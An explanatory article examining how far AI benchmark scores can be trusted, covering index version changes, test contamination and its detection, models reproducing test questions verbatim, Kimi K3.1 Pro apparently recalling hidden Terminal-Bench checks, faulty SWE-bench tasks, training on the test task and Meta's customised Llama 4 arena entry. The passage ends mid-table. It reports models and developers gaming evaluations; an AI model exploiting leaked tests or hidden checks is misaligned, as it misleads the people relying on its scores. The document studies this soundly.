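| Test | Private? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
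| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Five other tests | 35 of the 50 points of weight | 50% | | | About 0.5 |

Nearly seven of the 12 points come from two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. HLE-Diamond is a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had long been online. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model carries out scientific research tasks by typing commands into a computer. The one private test that version 5 added contributes about three points. Adding it could have widened the gap by more than that only if Kimi K3.1 Pro had been ahead on whatever it replaced.

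The figures for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are even more uneven. Its 13% score on Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for about seven points of its 26-point deficit, while FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for fewer than three.

A new public test is also fresh, because nobody has had time to train for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro got the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index. On the newer Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same kind of command-line setting, it got 34%, far behind the leaders. Training towards the older test would produce that pattern, but so would being good at software and poor at science, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

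Difficulty changed as well. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Its developers found that seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 16 points on those 40. If both models can also solve the 30 easy questions, the lead on all 70 would be about nine points. Dropping questions that every model gets right widens the gaps between models, even when none of their scores are inflated.

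Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, revised others and changed the weight of every subject. Coding and science together rose from 40% of the index in version 4.3 to half in version 5. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), who lists the index scores beside his descriptions of models, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

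### Three points was an unusually small gap

The starting point of the comparison matters too. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models at six points in April 2026 and about 13 a year earlier. It was three in July. When version 4.3 came out, the leading closed models scored 53 and the leading open-weight models 44, a gap of nine. The gap was back to three by late October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The jump to 12 was large, but the gap had been changing for months as companies released models and Artificial Analysis replaced tests.

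Ranks are even less stable because new models push others down, so a model could lose several places in a month without its own score changing. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra the day before version 5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the day after. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* puts Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 59. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

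Following the same models from one version to the next is more informative. In July, when private tests made up about 20% of the index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, 57. Under version 4.3, with 45% private, they scored 50, 47 and 44, so their order did not change. Kimi K3 lost the most, 13 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, lost nearly as much, 12.

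Scores changed less evenly in version 5. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's closed model, rose from 53 to 57, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32. GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead, and its lead grew from nine points to 25. The new tests clearly suit the closed models better. Part of the wider gap could come from open-weight models overfitting to the old tests. But Artificial Analysis notes that most of the open-weight models it tried scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A difference that large on this one public test would put a model about eight index points behind.

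Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon had no visible advantage over the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 2.0, where one would be expected if hidden questions were the main thing separating open from closed models. DeepSeek scored 28%. By IT之家's figures, Gemini scored 25.7%, despite being 18 points ahead in the index as a whole. The test has only 132 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the order of these two could be luck.

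### What a fair comparison needs

A test for overfitting needs public and hidden questions that differ only in whether developers could see them. The organiser would write one large pool of questions, divide it at random, publish one half and keep the other hidden. The organiser would then test the same models on both halves, with the same settings and scoring.

A random division can still leave one half slightly easier. Models that came out before the public half can serve as a check, since their developers can't have trained on it. The inflation of a newer model's public score is then roughly

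(its public score − its private score) − (the same difference for the older models)

If the older models score two points higher on the public half and the new one scores nine points higher, about seven points are inflation. This estimate works as long as the private half has stayed private and both halves have plenty of questions. With 1,000 questions in each half and scores around 50%, luck alone will often produce a difference of up to 4.4 points. ARC Prize's matched sets have 120 tasks each, so only a large gap could count as evidence that a particular model's public score is inflated.

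AA-Omniscience, one part of version 5, comes fairly close to this design. It is Artificial Analysis's own test of factual knowledge, and it also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. For version 5, the company removed the questions it had previously published, which should have lowered the scores of models that had memorised them. Scores fell by two points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so half the models lost almost nothing and a few lost considerably more.

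Not all of even those two points are inflation. Artificial Analysis also added new questions, corrected faulty ones, and removed questions that had become too easy, which would lower scores by itself. But the total could hide greater inflation on the public questions. If they made up a tenth of the old test, 20 points of inflation on them would have raised the overall score by only two. The result makes it unlikely that published questions were substantially raising most models' scores on this test, but it doesn't rule this out for any particular model.

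Along with the new test, Artificial Analysis released a new public set of questions, which it had adjusted so that models performed consistently on the public and private sets. Later models should therefore provide better evidence. If models released in 2027 score several points higher on the public set than on the private set, the most likely explanation will be contamination or training towards the public questions.

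### Are rankings safer than scores?

Moritz Hardt, in his essay on the science of benchmarks, argues that rankings are more dependable than scores. The classic example is the rebuilt ImageNet test, where scores depend on details such as how many workers agreed on a photograph's label. Those details affect all the models in much the same way, so the ranking holds even when the scores change.

Recent results give this some support. Revelo's *Code Index* ranks models on private sets of coding tasks taken from established benchmarks. Five of its models also had scores on the Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026, when that index was still mostly public. The Claude Opus 5 score comes from an Artificial Analysis update in August and the others from July:

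| Model | Intelligence Index | Revelo's private coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 35.6 |

The five models fall in the same order in both columns, even though one column covers many subjects and the other only coding. The sample is small, Revelo ran the models with different supporting software, and half a point separates the last two. But the matching order would be a surprising coincidence if public scores mostly measured who had trained hardest for the tests.

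Hardt's view depends on scores being inflated by roughly the same amount. If one developer trains for the test and another doesn't, the ranking can be wrong, as in his example of the weaker student who prepared better for the exam. ImageNet researchers all had the same training data, as did the competitors in each Kaggle contest, which kept their preparation fairly even. Today's developers choose their own data and mostly keep it secret, so there is much less reason to assume equal inflation.

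A ranking also depends on which abilities the test covers. Six models come first on at least one of version 5's nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads one despite being 12 points behind overall. Even when the questions are hidden, the benchmark's designers still have to decide how much each subject should count.

The evidence from 2026 fits a weaker version of Hardt's claim. A model with a large lead over another has usually stayed ahead when the questions changed, as with GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3. Small leads have always been unreliable, and the size of a lead can more than double between versions of a benchmark.

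A stable ranking is little help to a rule with a fixed threshold. In July 2026, six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index. When version 4.3 came out, only Anthropic and OpenAI did. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 stayed in the same order, but a law whose duties began above 50 would have stopped applying to all three.

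## Do test questions get into training data, and how can anyone tell?

The reassuring Kaggle results don't cover contamination, and language models certainly train on test questions in some cases. Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR gave a model from the Chinese company Baidu questions from well-known benchmarks (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, November 2026). The model answered them and then wrote out other questions from the same benchmarks, word for word and with the right answers. Measuring how far contamination has raised a score is much harder than showing that it happened.

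### How the questions get in

The most obvious route is the web, since a developer that trains on billions of web pages will pick up test questions that people have posted. Some of the material was online before the benchmark existed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tasks in SWE-bench come from public software projects, and many developers train on them. A model may have been trained on the bug report, the human programmers' solution and the release notes even if the benchmark itself was never in its training data.

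Developers usually filter web pages for quality before training, which can make contamination worse. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *GAPERON* the French and English language models they built at the French research institute Inria. They found that developers' automatic filters tend to give leaked test questions very high scores. If a filter keeps a tenth of all pages but nearly all of those with test questions, the share of test questions in the training data grows almost tenfold.

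People repost test sets in code repositories, translate them and build new benchmarks from them, so a developer who removes the original from its training data may miss the copies. HumanEval+, for example, reuses the 164 programming problems of an older benchmark, HumanEval. Test questions can also come from a developer's logs of tests run by outsiders, or the developer can add them to the training data on purpose.

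Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, an unusual piece of text that developers can search for to delete any document containing it. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering for these strings and protecting test files with passwords. A canary string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

### Looking for traces

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, with models' training data. Models did better on the problems most similar to something in the data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Having seen the problems in training may not explain the whole gap, since common programming exercises are both easier and more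 likely to be on the web.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces in the model itself. One sign is an unusually low loss. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text of *T* tokens is

−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39. If it gives the right token three chances in four, the loss is about 0.29. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a model should find a test question easier to predict if it has already seen it.

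But a low loss can also mean that the question is written in a predictable way, or that the model was trained on many similar ones. An examiner needs newly written questions for comparison and access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Even a convincing result may show only that the training data included the question, not that it included the answer.

A second method is to give the model the first half of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. If the second half contains arbitrary details, a correct completion is fairly good evidence that the question was in the training data. For example, one problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. A model that had never seen the problem would be unlikely to guess how many eggs she bakes into muffins. Many questions are less arbitrary, and a model can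 guess much of the second half from the first.

Neither method measures how much the score has risen. To measure that, researchers need new questions that match the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

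A lower score on fresh questions can show that the original score is inflated, provided that the two sets are equally hard, which the rebuilt ImageNet test showed is difficult to arrange. The drop can't show why the score is inflated. Training a model on thousands of only imitation GSM8K problems might produce the same drop as training it on the real ones.

The strongest evidence of contamination is when a model writes out complete test questions that were not in its instructions. A long question with its answer options is too specific for a model to produce by chance.

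### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for this in four base models. A base model has been through only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

The researchers gave each model between three and eight solved examples, followed by a question from a benchmark's test set. They turned off the signals that normally make a model stop, so it kept writing in the same format after answering. A model that hasn't seen the test should invent new questions. The researchers compared what each model wrote with the test set, excluding the questions they had supplied.

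They counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it in one piece, including all its answer options or background text and the correct answer. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization but didn't accept paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

Under this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval. It also leaked 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science and common sense), 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA (graduate-level science). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 74% of HumanEval but little else. The other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, leaked 9% and 7% of HumanEval, and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

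After answering one HumanEval problem, the Baidu model wrote out the next four in the order of the test file and reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. After one OpenBookQA question, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test completely. These details make coincidence even less likely, and the order suggests that the model trained on the test file itself or a copy of it, not just on web pages that discussed individual questions. Baidu may not have intended this, because a web crawl can also pick up a copy of the file.

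The researchers found that none of the models reproduced a complete problem with its answer from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but they note that this doesn't prove the models weren't trained on the problems. A model may have learned a question well enough to answer it without being able to reproduce it, or it may need a different prompt to reproduce it. Outsiders also can't run this check on closed models whose developers don't release the base version.

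### From first place to last

The researchers then calculated an Anti-Hack score, which gives models no credit for leaked questions but still counts those questions in the total. In the usual evaluation, the Baidu model solved all 164 HumanEval problems. It had leaked 158 of them, so its Anti-Hack score was 6 out of 164, or 3.7%.

Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the adjustment reversed the ranking:

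| Base model | Developer | Usual average | Adjusted average | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1st to 4th |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4th to 2nd |

HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three-quarters of the Baidu model's loss of 16.6 points.

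It would be a mistake to read 68.55 as the model's real ability. Suppose a model has leaked a share *L* of a test and could have answered a fraction *r* of those questions without having seen them. If the researchers have found all the leaks, then

real score = adjusted score + *L* × *r*

The adjusted score sets *r* to zero, so it is the lowest possible real score and usually far too low. On OpenBookQA, the Baidu model's adjusted score is 14.2%, but random guessing would get about 25% because each question has four options. The DeepSeek and Tencent models, which had leaked none of the test, both scored around 95%. If the Baidu model could have answered 95% of the leaked questions unaided, its real score would also be about 95%.

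The published figures also make it possible to work out how well the Baidu model did on the questions it hadn't leaked:

| Benchmark | Leaked by the Baidu model | Its usual score | Its adjusted score | Its score on the other questions | DeepSeek and Tencent models' usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 problems) | 76%, 89% |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 96%, 95% |
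| GSM8K | 80% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% | 84%, 85% |
| GPQA | 35% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 51%, 48% |

The GPQA row is the most informative because many questions remain after the leaked ones are removed. The Baidu model got 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the other 293. If the two groups were equally hard and the 293 were new to the model, contamination inflated its GPQA score by about nine points. On OpenBookQA the same calculation gives about one point, even though far more of that test had leaked, because knowing the answers adds little when the questions are already easy.

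The 293 questions may not have been new to the model, however, because it could have seen the whole test and written out only a third of it. The adjusted score still counts correct answers to any leaked questions the researchers missed, so it is a true minimum only if they found every leak. On HumanEval+, the strict rule excluded few of the problems that the Baidu model reproduced, because the model wrote out 99% of them but only 6% with the exact solution stored in that version of the test. Its adjusted score on HumanEval+ is therefore still 79%, compared with 3.7% on HumanEval, although the problems are the same. When the researchers counted every question that a model reproduced, with or without the answer, the Baidu model's average fell further, to 60.93.

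The adjustment can also remove credit for questions that didn't leak. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. Because of such matches, the researchers counted between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models. They say these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but they still deducted the marks, which accounts for about a third of the DeepSeek model's 1.5-point loss.

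The fall from first to last therefore doesn't show that the Baidu model is the weakest of the four. Its developer's choices may have inflated its average by much less than 16.6 points. Excluding WinoGrande, the model leaked at least 5% of each of eight benchmarks. If its real score on each of the eight were only the average of the DeepSeek and Tencent models' scores, its overall average would be about 81, still narrowly the highest. This figure depends on a guess about how well the model would do unaided. Its real average could be anywhere from below 69 to 85, so nobody can tell from these results where it ranks.

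### Small changes and hidden rules

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and it is harder to detect when these models reproduce a test from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats two recent studies of such models. Both studies concern agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line.

In the first, published in October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made small changes, such as requiring lower-case filenames, to 89 familiar coding tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. They updated the solutions and automatic checks to match. The altered set is called MaxxBench. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, tests how well agents add features to software. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, its problems are harder to diagnose than SWE-bench's and need more code. Lo and Lo found that their changes sharply reduced many agents'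 scores.

The repeat study found the same for two open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. With 89 tasks, each of these scores has a standard error of four or five points, so the falls are probably real, but the difference between them (15.8 points versus 13.3) could easily be luck.

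Memorised solutions would produce such a fall, because a model that has memorised the old solution may repeat it even though the task has changed. Training on similar tasks would also produce one. The altered tasks may also just be harder, since an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could make the same kind of change to tasks that no model could have seen. If scores on those tasks also fell by ten points, overfitting would not explain most of the drop.

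The original scores are not very stable either. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. Kimi was 1.5 points behind DeepSeek in those results but eight points ahead in the repeat study, which used only the 89 tasks and ran the agents with its own software. The change of set-up seems to have moved Kimi's score about half as much as the change of tasks did.

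The second study is better evidence that a model has seen a particular test. Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, checks an agent's work automatically. The agent can't see the checks while it works, but the benchmark is public, so the checks could end up in training data. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in these hidden checks as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

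One task asks for a four-part piece in the style of a Bach chorale. It doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden checks do. When researchers in the repeat study asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden checks. This example isn't conclusive, because a model that had learned the standard ranges for a choir might assume them. The contradicted rule is more convincing, because a model that was only making sensible assumptions should have dropped them when they conflicted with the task.

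The researchers used an automatic judge to count how often this happened, with one attempt at each task:

| Situation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

For the second row, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning, which makes recall more likely. The first row is closer to ordinary testing. A nine-to-one split would rarely happen by chance.

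The contrast between the two models suggests that the exposure came after the first stage of training. According to IT之家, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. If the practice tasks included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, the model could have learned the hidden rules from the rewards alone. The text of the checks could also have been in the training data, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

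Neither result shows how much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's Terminal-Bench score is inflated. If the model passed all nine of those tasks only because it knew the hidden rules, the inflation would be 14 points. It may have failed some of them, or been able to pass some without knowing the rules, so the true figure is probably lower. But 14 points is about twice the model's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was seven or eight points by IT之家's figures.

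### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It stopped because of contamination, which raises scores, and because many of the tests were faulty, a separate problem that mostly lowers them.

The original SWE-bench marked some correct solutions as wrong, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of those 500, and progress had slowed. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500.

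Some of the tests required details that the task description left out. In one case, a function had to be called "get_annotation", so a program that worked correctly but used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests also covered two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time.

A capable model that had never seen the benchmark should fail most of the 82 faulty tasks, which would limit its score to about 84%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model seems to have learned this from the project's release notes, not necessarily from the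 benchmark.

Contamination therefore helps most where a test is unfair. A model that has memorized the original solution can reproduce the function name the test requires, which an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the solution would have to guess. If memorization accounted for all 31 tasks, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, although the model may have guessed some of the missing details.

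OpenAI also tested for contamination directly, using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting it. One AI judge rated how much each model had memorized. In the strongest cases, another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much of the solution. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

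All three models had memorised some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line piece of code and the programmer's comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced details of the problem and the exact solution. This is strong evidence that those solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI published examples without a total, so it is unclear how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorised. Ganhotra criticises the company for not releasing its findings for each task, which would have let others recalculate the scores without the bad tasks.

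OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where its search had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions. These made up between 4% and 9% of the benchmark, depending on whether AI agents or human engineers classified the tasks. Models must have passed some of the other broken tasks by luck, by guessing well what the tests checked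 for, or from memory.

Developers now acknowledge in their own announcements that their models may have memorised test questions. Ganhotra points to footnotes about memorisation beside the coding scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, though both companies continued to report the scores.

### Training on the test on purpose

Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated their own models. They had chosen their training data for good writing instead of educational content, and the models wrote well but did badly on benchmarks. To make a version called Garlic, they continued training a partly trained model on a mixture of ordinary data and benchmark test sets.

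Garlic's scores rose to the level of competing models, but its general writing got moderately worse. Even when test sets made up 75% of the training mixture, the models did only somewhat better than comparable open ones. Scores also rose on benchmarks that Godey and colleagues had left out of this last stage of training.

That last result means that comparing scores on old and fresh questions can underestimate the effect of contamination. Suppose a model would score 60% on both an old test and a matching new one. After its developer trains it on the old test's answers, it scores 85% on the old test and 68% on the new one. An examiner would measure a gap of 17 points, although the training had raised the published score by 25. If the new score had risen to 80%, the gap would be only five points, and the examiner might conclude that the model had barely been trained on the old test.

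If inflation is defined as the difference from fresh questions, it would be 17 points in the first case, and the other eight points would count as a real improvement on questions of that kind. That improvement may still be of little use outside tests. Practice with multiple-choice questions can teach a model how to choose between four options, which helps on every multiple-choice benchmark. Garlic got better at benchmarks but worse at ordinary writing.

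A small gap is therefore good evidence that a model can answer new questions of the same kind about as well as the old ones. It isn't evidence that the developer kept the test out of the training data, or that the model is equally good at the work the test is meant to represent.

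## How else can a developer raise a published score?

Training a model for a particular benchmark can raise its score without any leaked questions. Multiple-choice benchmarks usually list four options, and the model must respond with a letter. A base model may be able to produce the correct answer but be bad at choosing the matching letter. Its developer can train it to choose the right letter with questions from other tests.

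### Practising for the test

A developer can also train a model for the kind of task a benchmark uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". Some developers do it openly by including question-and-answer exercises in the first stage of training. Others do it less directly, by trying several mixtures of training data and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

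To find out how much this matters, the researchers compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, around the time developers' technical reports began to mention these practices. Models trained with more computation score higher anyway, so they fitted an equation to separate the two effects:

score = *r* + α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *C* is training computation, *r* is the score from random guessing, and *c* is the value of log *C* at which models start to score above *r*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

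They then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' lead was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. The older models had gained much more from the extra training, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points. The newer models gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

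Even after this much practice, scores rose steadily with training computation, so the practice had not made all the models look equal. The researchers also trained copies of a group of older models on the practice material. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, but the gap disappeared once both groups had trained on the practice material.

Contamination could also have put the newer models ahead, if they had seen more of the test questions. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the same questions in different formats. They used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles. Evaluators normally run both tests without showing the model the options, and count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In that format, newer and older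 models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Removing the listed options from MMLU reduced their lead from about seven points to less than one. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats, so the newer models were probably better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions.

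The practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had scored clearly higher than Meta's Llama 2 models trained with similar compute, and the Pythia models, built for research, had done no better than guessing. After it, all three families had nearly the same scores for a given amount of training compute. The original ranking seems to have reflected mainly how much practice each family had already received.

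The results cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the researchers found similar results for 36 chat models and on five other benchmarks. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outsiders often don't have for closed models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this practice cheating. They compare it with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison fits because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions is better at them, and a test on fresh questions in the same format might find no inflation. But the higher MMLU score isn't evidence that the model knows more. The researchers recommend giving every model the same practice before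 comparing them, because they doubt that anyone can prevent developers from training models this way or reliably detect it.

Lack of practice can also make a model look less capable than it is. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP of training computation. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth as much. Someone using MMLU as a rule-out test could have ruled out models that needed only a little more training to do well.

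### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to leak. A visitor types any request, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers, LMArena, then give each model a strength π so that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

They convert the strengths into points, as in chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

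On 5 April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported an arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The score came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) briefly acknowledges, and not from the version that people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently gave longer answers than its rivals, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It ranked second overall but fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The downloadable version, which LMArena tested separately, ranked 32nd on 12 April. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters, and promised to tighten its own policies.

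The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places exaggerates the drop in performance. Meta denied having trained on test sets, and it could have achieved the arena result without doing so. But readers who thought the model they were downloading had scored 1417 were wrong. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he left the company that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

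### How much does private testing help?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private Meta models in the arena in the run-up to the release. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. The arena published a score only for a version that the developer released, so a company could see all its scores before deciding which version to release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

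Singh and colleagues tried the method by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary chance, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits. With margins that wide, picking the better of two identical copies would gain about six points on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

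Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about how much a developer gains by picking the best of many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

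LMArena's figure is reasonable for luck alone. If every version got 3,000 votes, each score would have a standard error of around six points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. To gain 50 or 100 points, a developer would need versions that differ in how much voters like them.

LMArena sees no harm in that kind of gain, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. The Llama 4 case shows a problem with this view, which is that new votes remove the luck in a score but not the effect of any preference voters have for long answers and emoticons. Whether the chosen version is better for its users depends on whether they want the same things as the arena's voters.

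Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by an earlier reply from LMArena because he thought it avoided the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models, publish the best score and withhold the others. This also hides how often a company's models do badly. LMArena says that every developer may test privately and that its policy has been public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test at a time, perhaps to three.

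Private versions also collect visitors' requests, which a developer can use for training. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena, and had another AI model judge the answers.

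| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
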